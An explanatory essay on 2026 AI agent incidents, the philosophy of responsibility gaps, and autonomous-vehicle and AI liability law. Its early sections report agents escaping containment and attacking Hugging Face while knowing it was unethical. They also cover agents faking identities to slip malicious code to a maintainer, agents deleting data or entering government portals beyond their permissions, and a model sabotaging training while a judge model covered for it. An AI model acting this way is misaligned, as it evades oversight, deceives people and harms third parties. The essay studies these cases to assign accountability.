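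The experiment explains how an incident like the escape can begin, but it doesn't establish how often a request for help would grow into an attack. It wasn't designed to reproduce the escape or any takeover of machines.

### Fake identities in a British test

An agent can also try to get past a barrier by persuading the person who guards it. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, they invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

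The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to escape. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Hindustan Times. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but that isn't an estimate of how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use, because the institute was testing cybersecurity abilities, which gives an agent more reasons and opportunities to deceive people than most office work does.

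The agents didn't take control of the maintainer's project. Their effort to insert the code counts as a blocked attempt in Bouke's terms, although they had already contacted a real person under false identities. The case was an unauthorised act, as were most of the other incidents of 2026, such as a Claude model deleting a real business's records and an OpenAI agent entering Australian government health portals. But it shows that the last safeguard may be one volunteer who reads a request carefully, and Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that many people would not do so.

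### How serious is the record?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators in the METR inquiry, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it might be the last one people get. Considerable evidence supports this view. Hundreds of agents worked together on a project that no person had assigned, and some sacrificed their own tasks for it. OpenAI's attempt to shut them out in early July failed within days. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training and found that the model's unauthorised probing of its surroundings had become more common as training went on, partly because it had been rewarded. A company that doesn't notice this may train its next model to be better at such probing.

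The agents also sought administrator rights because these would help them pass a test, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. A more capable group with a longer-lasting goal would have more time to use such rights.

On the milder reading, the agents behaved unusually because OpenAI put them in very unusual conditions. It asked persistent agents to hack things, removed safeguards that its products have, gave some agents impossible tasks, and connected them all to the same service. OpenAI says the tendency to compromise its infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its products. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are the company's own and some are preliminary, but they make it plausible that fairly ordinary precautions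 would have prevented the attack.

The agents' motives also seem narrow. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR later reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway, which contradicts Fortune's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

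Most other incidents look even less like a takeover. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 cases of real-world harm, ten of which were breaches of containment. The most common harm was lost data, and 62 of the 72 cases involved no attacker. Agents typically did what someone had asked but overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

The milder reading seems right about the agents' aims and how much they achieved. The agents coordinated without permission and controlled some machines for a time before people recovered them. The graver reading better describes the recovery. OpenAI's staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, and they found the last running version of the model family almost a week after they thought they had shut the whole family down. They had a working override throughout, but for much of that time they didn't know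 they needed to use it.

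## Who is morally responsible when no person chose the harmful act?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though the company had only asked each agent to pass a test. An employee who had ordered the attack would be to blame, but philosophers have argued for twenty years about whether anyone deserves blame when nobody ordered it.

Responsibility for harm caused by an ordinary machine usually depends on whether the machine behaved as expected. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down their house, they are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The same rule applies to more complicated machines, because the operating manual gives users control by telling them how the machine will behave.

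A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. He doesn't regard such errors as ordinary defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

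Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a more serious case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Combining the two papers gives the responsibility-gap argument:

1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if that person had enough control over it and could foresee it.
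2. The makers and users of learning machines lack that control or foresight for some of what the machines do.
3. The machines can't bear blame either.
4. So for some harms, nobody can fairly bear the blame.

Matthias argues mainly for step 2 and sets aside whether a machine could be to blame. Sparrow argues for step 3. He adds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons because using them would be unfair either to the victims or to an officer punished for something outside the officer's control.

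### Control over a risk

Another of Matthias's examples suggests a reply to step 2. Software looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, in places with no specialist to check its results. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it more often reports one that isn't there. Suppose it wrongly diagnoses 3 percent of healthy people, and a clinic uses it to test 10,000 of them. Nobody can predict which people will be misdiagnosed, but the clinic can be nearly certain that there will be between 250 and 350. The clinic can reduce that number with a second test, or avoid the errors altogether by not using the software. It therefore foresees and controls the risk, though not any particular diagnosis.

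Matthias dismisses this kind of reply in a footnote, on the grounds that a statistic doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make errors. That is true, but a guarantee seems too much to ask. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd doesn't know whom the bullet will hit, and we blame them for the death anyway. The clinic is different because its risk may be worth taking. If it is, the clinic owes the misdiagnosed patients an explanation and perhaps an apology, but doesn't deserve blame. If it skipped a cheap second test, it deserves blame for that.

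Sparrow accepts part of this. If a weapon's autonomy only makes it unpredictable, he thinks the officer who uses it is responsible for what it does, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. In his view, a gap in responsibility opens when the machine really chooses its own targets, though he admits that he can't fully explain what real choice adds to unpredictability. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too young to be responsible for what they do and whose commanders don't control them. This comparison may weaken his argument, because most people would hold the adults who armed the children responsible for the killings.

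Controlling a risk doesn't make someone responsible for harms that nobody could have imagined. It may never have occurred to the robot dog's makers that it would gallop. Such cases leave a gap in responsibility, but it usually lasts only until the first warning. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the agents' message board. From then on, the company could foresee more unauthorised coordination, even if few people would have predicted an attack on another company.

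### Who is supervising the machine?

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that philosophers have treated machines as too independent. An automated car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop or update it. But it doesn't choose its destination, and it can't defend its driving against criticism, which he thinks a responsible agent must be able to do. He therefore describes the car as collaborating with the people who set its goals and supervise it.

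Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. We hold the adult responsible. He would identify the equivalent person for a machine by asking who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

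Under nearly all the answers, people at OpenAI are responsible for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) similarly objects to the claim that the model "went rogue". No person directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, but people had chosen the task, the safeguards and the sandbox.

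The bank robbery differs from this case because the adult wanted the robbery to happen. A closer comparison might be a parent who sends a child out to raise money for school, praises persistence, ignores the neighbors' complaints, and then learns that the child has been breaking into houses. The parent isn't a burglar but deserves a lot of blame. Nyholm's questions identify who should answer for a machine, but those people may be less guilty than if they had chosen the act.

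Nyholm concedes that genuine responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of a machine completely. He also finds it hard to divide responsibility when the people involved don't form an obvious team, as when an owner chooses where a car goes and the manufacturer keeps updating how it drives. De Jong (2019) replies in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that worries about gaps are still justified in these cases.

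Companies can disagree about who is responsible. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in 2016, Google said it bore "some responsibility". Later that year, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible".

### Could the machine take the blame?

Sparrow considers ways to punish a robot, such as docking its wages, restraining it or destroying it. He thinks none of these would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

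People do blame machines. *Who Is to Blame*, a paper on virtual agents, cites research in which American students held computers responsible for incidents, and other work in which users held an agent more responsible if it seemed more autonomous. These reactions aren't evidence about whether machines deserve blame.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can include new kinds of machines. He seems right about some of these practices. People already ask AI systems to explain what they did, and correct or restrict them if the explanation is bad. But a bereaved family that wants someone to feel remorse won't get it from a retrained model. John Danaher, another philosopher, calls this a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but can't find anyone who deserves it.

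### Filling the gap or leaving it open

Someone could agree in advance to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility, and think that a person of high enough standing could accept it for a military robot. This removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, because the person punished would have agreed to it. It would work best if the volunteer could also refuse to let the robot be used. Otherwise an army or a company could pay someone to be its scapegoat.

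In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment. Commanders who tell themselves that nobody can be to blame have less reason to ask how the weapon might fail.

Danaher has since argued that we should welcome some gaps. In a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it, the person who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine decide might prevent that. The argument is plausible if the patients' claims are equal, in which case a coin toss would work just as well. It is less convincing if the machine ranks patients by criteria that a person wrote, because that person has made a choice the patients may want to challenge.

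Much of this debate is about blame, but other kinds of responsibility can also be missing. An example is the agent from the start of this reference that deleted a hospital's appointment records.

| What may be missing | How it might be missing at the hospital | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: someone who deserves blame | Everyone followed the rules and nobody expected the deletion | Clear duties, and training so that someone understands both the agent and their own role |
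| Moral accountability: someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | The manager can't tell a patient why her appointment vanished | Agents whose decisions their users can follow |
| Public accountability: an institution that can explain itself to the public | The hospital has no record to show an inspector | Logs, audits, and inspectors who can demand them |
| Active responsibility: people who try to prevent harm | The engineers thought backups were somebody else's job | Education, and enough time and authority to raise concerns |

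A volunteer who accepts blame fills only the first gap. Danaher's case for leaving a gap open is also strongest for that gap, because a patient who didn't get the ventilator still deserves an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Computers make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility.

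For example, suppose a harmful action by an agent has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. The action then succeeds 1 time in 1,000. Three managers, unaware of one another, each loosen one safeguard to save time, so that it fails half the time. Any one of these changes would have raised the chance of harm to 1 in 200. Together they raise it to 1 in 8:

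0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Each manager can truthfully say that their own change would have done little harm by itself. Unlike in a responsibility gap, there is some blame to share, because all three were a little careless. But their individual carelessness doesn't seem to account for a risk 125 times as high as before. Much of the responsibility belongs to whoever should have tracked all three changes. If that was nobody's job, it belongs to the people who organised the work that way.

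### The nearest person

When blame is hard to divide among many people, it may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

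On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that she was looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had some control and failed to use it.

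Uber had made several decisions that left her as the main safeguard:

- The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Uber had disabled the emergency braking built into the Volvo while its own system was driving.
- When Uber's software recognised an emergency, it waited a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms.
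- Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of how drivers behaved.

The NTSB found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's weak safety culture contributed to it. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023.

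Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she was at fault. But Uber had given her alone a long, dull task at which people predictably fail, and then rarely checked how she was doing it. Applying the tracing condition for meaningful human control means looking for a person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it, which leads to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez. Prosecuting only her left out much of the explanation for Herzberg's death.

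Ordinary people might divide the blame in a similar way. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver drove and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both a human and a machine made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

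The Tempe crash belongs to the second kind, because both the software and the driver failed. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may therefore underreact to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could leave the cars poorly regulated. Their participants judged short descriptions, though, and might have blamed the car more after hearing weeks of evidence about its software.

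### An outage at Amazon

The person nearest to a failure can get the blame in office work too. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in an outage at the company's cloud business the previous December. The newspaper's unnamed sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes without the usual approval from a second person. The agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours.

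Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to examine their costs, in one region.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because one account relies on unnamed employees and the other comes from the company that sells the tool. But the accounts are compatible on the main point, because an agent can choose a destructive action that it was able to carry out only because someone set its permissions wrongly. "User error" describes the wrong permissions but not the agent's choice. It also suggests that only the engineer was involved, although somebody else presumably decided how the company grants permissions and when a second person has to approve a change. Amazon said it had since introduced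 safeguards such as mandatory peer review, which suggests that the error wasn't only the engineer's.

*Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, the preprint on AI systems that oversee other AI systems, divides responsibility into five layers that help to separate these roles. In this case, they might apply as follows:

- Design responsibility would belong to the people who built Kiro and chose its default settings.
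- Operational responsibility would belong to the engineers who used it.
- Institutional responsibility would belong to the managers who set the approval rules, and to any regulator.
- Functional responsibility would belong to Kiro, but only in the sense that it had a task and that logs can show how it carried it out. The preprint doesn't treat machines as moral agents.
- Behavioral responsibility would belong to whoever designed the habits that the tool encourages, such as approving its requests without reading them.

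The preprint holds that responsibility depends on control over a system's design and institutions, not on how close someone was to the decision. This is a good corrective to the moral crumple zone. It helps less in deciding how much blame each layer deserves when several fail at once, which is the problem of many hands. A company could also assign responsibilities so that most of them fall on its most junior staff. The preprint recommends that people document who holds which responsibility in a system as they design and deploy it. That seems wise, since people are likely to divide duties more fairly before they know who will be blamed for a failure.

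### What a delegate has to lose

Amazon claims that the same thing could have happened by hand, but an engineer about to delete a working environment would probably have hesitated, partly because a bad mistake could get them fired. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this difference the accountability asymmetry.

DeBardeleben's main example is a physics simulation that keeps failing. Loosening one of its accuracy checks would let it finish but might hide an error in the science. A scientist tempted to do this knows that colleagues may find out and that the scientist's own career could suffer. An agent with the same access has no career to damage, and although the laboratory can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down afterwards, he regards this as engineering, not as a penalty that the agent had reason to fear when it acted. Even an agent that can predict the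 consequences has nothing of its own at stake.

Giving agents something to lose is one possible answer, but DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival or reputation might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes.

His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much sanctions improve people's behavior, and he accepts that they are often weak or unfair. Training also shapes an agent before it acts. A model trained not to loosen accuracy checks might keep to them more reliably than a tired scientist with a deadline. The asymmetry probably matters most in situations the model wasn't trained for. A human worker in the frozen-food warehouse might have hesitated to warm a room full of ice cream, even though nobody had mentioned it, for fear of getting into trouble.

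DeBardeleben therefore wants the surrounding system to provide the caution that a person gets from fearing consequences. The process that proposes a change should not be its only approver or auditor, and the reviewer should have a different task, different information or a different design. A second AI model isn't automatically independent. He cites a simulation by Anthropic in which one model sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage.

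DeBardeleben partly agrees with the obvious reply that nobody expects an autopilot to fear for its career, because the law can hold the company that builds or uses it responsible. He doesn't want to shift blame from the company to the model. But he argues that a company's liability affects what an agent does only if the company acts on it beforehand, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions or requiring a second approval for irreversible changes.

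## Whom does the law treat as the one in control?

A company can act on its liability beforehand only if it knows it will be liable. This is often unclear when a machine did the driving or wrote the message, because traffic law and much of negligence law assume a person did it. Lawmakers have started to fill the gap, often by naming someone as the operator, the manufacturer or the person in charge. They do so for a particular purpose, such as deciding who gets a ticket, so one party can be a car's "operator" under traffic law while another pays for the damage.

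### Naming an operator

Under Florida's original rule, given in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), the operator was the person who "causes the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage", even from outside the car. The legislature replaced that rule in 2019. Under the current text, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), an engaged driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle", whether or not anyone is inside.

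This is a legal fiction, and it applies only to the state's traffic chapter. A driving system can't pay a fine or help an injured cyclist, so the legislature had to exempt driverless cars from some of an operator's duties after a crash, such as giving information and aid, according to a bill summary from the Florida Senate.

Calling the software the operator also leaves open who compensates the cyclist. Florida requires driverless cars to carry $1 million of liability cover, but Legal Reader, a legal news site, notes that this requirement doesn't settle who is at fault. *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026) found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous vehicle as of June 2026.

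Texas used to treat the owner of the driving system as the car's operator, but only when judging whether the car had obeyed traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the system itself the operator but sends any citation to the vehicle's owner. If a company runs the car under a state authorization, the company gets the citation instead. Unlike the Texas law, Florida's traffic statute doesn't clearly separate the operator from the party that answers for it.

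The Texas rule works well for a robotaxi fleet, because the company can take its cars off the road or press the developer for a fix. It is harder on private owners. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, people who own a self-driving car for personal use don't need an authorization, so they would get the ticket for an illegal turn that they neither chose nor could have prevented. An owner who lends a car to a friend often has to pay the friend's parking fines too, but can choose who borrows it.

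The Texas definition of driving also separates regulating a process from setting its goal. It covers steering, braking and deciding when to change lanes, but excludes "determining destinations or waypoints". A passenger who chooses the destination is like the tenant who sets the thermostat, and by law isn't driving.

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless commercial services in the state. The department can restrict or revoke the authorization if a car's operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but the company first gets a chance to fix the problem. The department does not expect to do so over less serious complaints. If a robotaxi illegally passed a school bus, as one did in Austin, its company would get a citation, but its authorization would be at risk only if the department thought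 a serious injury was likely.

### California's notices

In late 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't give anyone a ticket, and explained on Facebook that "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car commits such a violation.

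According to Popular Science, a notice carries no fine. It goes on record with the state's motor vehicle department, which can consider a company's notices when deciding whether the company keeps its permit. Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at Berkeley, compares this to the regulation of power plants, which may lose their permits if they pollute too much.

Robotaxi companies still have to pay parking tickets, because the tickets go to a car's registered owner regardless of who parked it. Waymo's cars got 589 in San Francisco in 2024, totaling $65,065, or about $110 each. A robotaxi company therefore pays a fine for blocking a driveway but not for running a red light. Losing a permit would cost it far more than any fine, but a regulator may hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty, and a company that expects this has less reason to worry about each notice.

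These rules also depend on knowing which company to notify, which is easy while a few firms build and run their own fleets. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, expects that one company might develop the driving system, another install it and a third buy the cars. The notice would then have to reach the company that can change the software, which may not be the one that holds the permit.

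### Britain's person in charge who isn't driving

Britain has the most detailed scheme, although most of it isn't in force yet. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". "Control" here means only control of the car's motion. A passenger who chooses the destination has none of it, and neither does an engineer who could rewrite the software overnight. The Act gives duties to such people and companies under other names:

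- An authorised self-driving entity is the company with "general responsibility" for ensuring that the car continues to drive itself safely and legally.
- A no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed company that detects and deals with problems on journeys where nobody in the car needs to be able to drive.
- A user-in-charge is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it.

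The user-in-charge is in much the same position as Di Nucci's driving instructor. Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), they commit no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds, the self-driving entity may face civil sanctions instead. But the immunity wouldn't excuse someone who was unfit or unqualified to drive, or who left the car in an illegal parking place.

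The immunity can also end during a journey. When the car needs a person to take over, it issues a "transition demand" that gives the person a limited time to prepare, and it has to keep driving safely during that time.

| What happens | Is the user-in-charge protected? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light after 8 seconds | Yes |
| The person takes over after 9 seconds, too late to stop for a red light, and drives as well as anyone could | Yes, because the car caused the offence before the handover |
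| Nobody takes over, and the car runs a red light after 12 seconds | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of a response, as the rules require |

People who claim the immunity have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time hadn't run out. They will usually need the car's records to do that.

These rules allow for a supervisor's need for time and a clear warning, which the safety driver in the Tempe crash never got from her car. They allow less for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators. After a handover, the person must legally drive like a "careful and competent driver", however long it has been since they last drove.

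The Act also makes it an offence to use a car on the road with no person in a position to control it, unless an authorised system is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. The government expects the remaining parts of the Act to come into force in late 2027, according to its guide for companies, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

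### The doubt about London's robotaxis

An older British law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, already covers compensation. If an automated car causes an accident while "driving itself", its insurer is liable for the damage, and the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer. This avoids the responsibility gap, at least for compensation, because the victim can be paid before anyone works out what went wrong.

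It isn't clear that this protects people from the first robotaxis in London, where Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible, even while the software is driving. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that a driver briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration two days before the launch.

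Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored". The London cars seem to fail that test whenever their drivers have to watch the road. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the driver's role appears to exclude strict liability (liability without proof of fault). It adds that the answer depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not just on whether somebody is in the seat.

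The second obstacle is that the Act covers only vehicles on an official list. The government publishes that list in *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), which still had no vehicles on it in May 2026. Companies can get a car listed through the government's pilot scheme, unless the car needs a safety driver. If a car isn't listed, the Act doesn't help a victim, even under a generous reading of "driving itself".

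A pedestrian hit by one of these cars would therefore probably have to use the ordinary law of negligence. If the driver had time to brake and didn't, that should be fairly simple, since the driver's motor insurance would pay. It is harder if the car swerves without warning half a second before the impact. The driver may have done nothing wrong, and the pedestrian would then need to show that the software was defective or that a company had been careless. The companies hold most of the evidence that insurers will want, which, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*, includes what the sensors detected and whether the system asked the driver to take over.

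So the law may protect people better from a car with nobody at the wheel than from the same car with a human supervisor. Parliament presumably didn't intend this. Under the 2018 Act, either a person or a machine is driving, and a supervised robotaxi fits neither description. Extending the insurer's liability to any car whose software was steering would close the gap, and the insurer could still claim against a careless driver afterwards.

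### When the manufacturer still has control

A driver who makes a mistake may not be the only one liable for a crash. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her companion. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the system's speed control.

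In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in 2025 assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company owed

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

Legal Reader reports that a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and that the jury had faulted a design that didn't allow enough for distracted drivers. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

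Under almost any definition in traffic law, the driver was in control of the car. The jury evidently thought that a company could share the blame for how a person used, or failed to use, that control. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and an appeal court could reduce the punitive damages, which made up most of the award, without changing the company's 33 percent share of the blame.

European law now defines a manufacturer's control more directly. The EU's revised product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Under the older rules, manufacturers could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they first sold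 the product. That defence suits a product that stays the same after sale better than a car that gets new software every month.

The directive therefore introduces the term "manufacturer's control". Manufacturers have it if they carry out or consent to a change to the product, or if they have "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". They can't use the old defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety, which counters the argument made by the maker of Matthias's elevator.

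This is control in Dennett's sense, because it depends on what the manufacturer *can* do. A company that could send an update has control even if it never does. The British definition leaves out the engineer who could rewrite the software overnight, while the European one is mostly about that engineer's employer. Both definitions suit their purposes, since enforcing traffic law requires knowing who is moving the car at that moment, but compensation can depend on who could have prevented the crash a month earlier.

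### One collision under three laws

Suppose a driverless taxi with nobody in the front seats turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist because a recent software update made it misjudge her speed. One company developed the driving system and another runs the fleet. The cyclist had no lights, so a court considers her 20 percent to blame. Her losses are 100,000 in the local currency. In the British version of this case, the car is listed and insured. In the European version, it reached the market after the directive took effect.

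| | Florida | Britain | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can claim from | The developer, the fleet company or both | The car's insurer | The manufacturer of the car or its software |
| What she has to prove | That a company was negligent or the product defective | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | That the product was defective and this caused her injury |
| What she gets | Each company's share of the blame, up to 80,000 in all | 80,000 | 80,000 |
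| What happens next | Nothing more between the companies, since each has paid its own share | The insurer can claim against the developer | The manufacturer may claim against others who were at fault |

In Florida, a jury might put 50 percent of the blame on the developer and 30 percent on the fleet company. The cyclist would have to collect $50,000 from one and $30,000 from the other, and would bear the loss if either couldn't pay. The driving system is legally the "operator", but it has no money, so that label might help her only indirectly. Florida courts have long held car owners liable for the negligence of people they allow to drive, and her lawyer could argue that this rule now covers software, though no reported decision settles the point.

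In Britain, she needs to know very little about the software. In the EU, she has to prove a defect, which could be expensive. A court may presume one, though, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The directive doesn't replace national traffic law. In Germany, for instance, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries it causes, so she would probably start with the keeper's insurer.

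The totals in the table are the same because the example assumes that she wins. In practice, the cost and risk of proving her case could easily matter more than the wording of the rule, and on that measure the British scheme is the best of the three for her. Putting a safety driver in the British car would probably remove that advantage.

### Blaming the AI

A California law known as AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out one version of an argument some defendants may make, that nobody at the company did anything wrong because the machine acted by itself.

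This doesn't make the defendant liable. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still show that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was partly to blame. In terms of the responsibility-gap argument, defendants can't claim that they didn't act just because the machine did, but they can still argue about foresight. A developer might say that no reasonable company would have predicted what its agent did, though that defence gets weaker with each published incident.

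Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, over a much smaller sum. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after his trip. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it seemed to treat the chatbot as responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

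*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. The reasoning seems right, though, because it would be strange if a company were responsible for the text on its website but not for what the website's chatbot tells customers.

### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

Calling software an "agent" causes confusion because, in law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. The agent owes that person, the principal, loyalty and can be sued for breaking that duty. Software can't agree to anything in this sense or be sued. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, published in 2006, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

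For contracts, this mostly helps the other party. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about the deal or read its terms. If the warehouse's orchestrator orders fish, the warehouse is probably bound by the order.

Treating software as a tool can make accident claims harder to prove. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. A tool can't be negligent, so a victim usually has to show that a person was careless or a product was defective. Suppose the orchestrator uses another company's refrigeration agent, which ruins a customer's stock. If an employee had ruined it, the customer would only have to show that the employee was careless at work. With software, the customer has to show what the warehouse or the supplier did wrong, and the evidence may be hard to find in the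 records of several companies.

Criminal law has a similar difficulty. In the Medicare portal case, one of the unauthorised acts of 2026, an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only for a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The agent isn't a person, so its written reasoning can't count as the required intent. If nobody at the company wanted it to enter the portals, no employee seems to meet the definition either.

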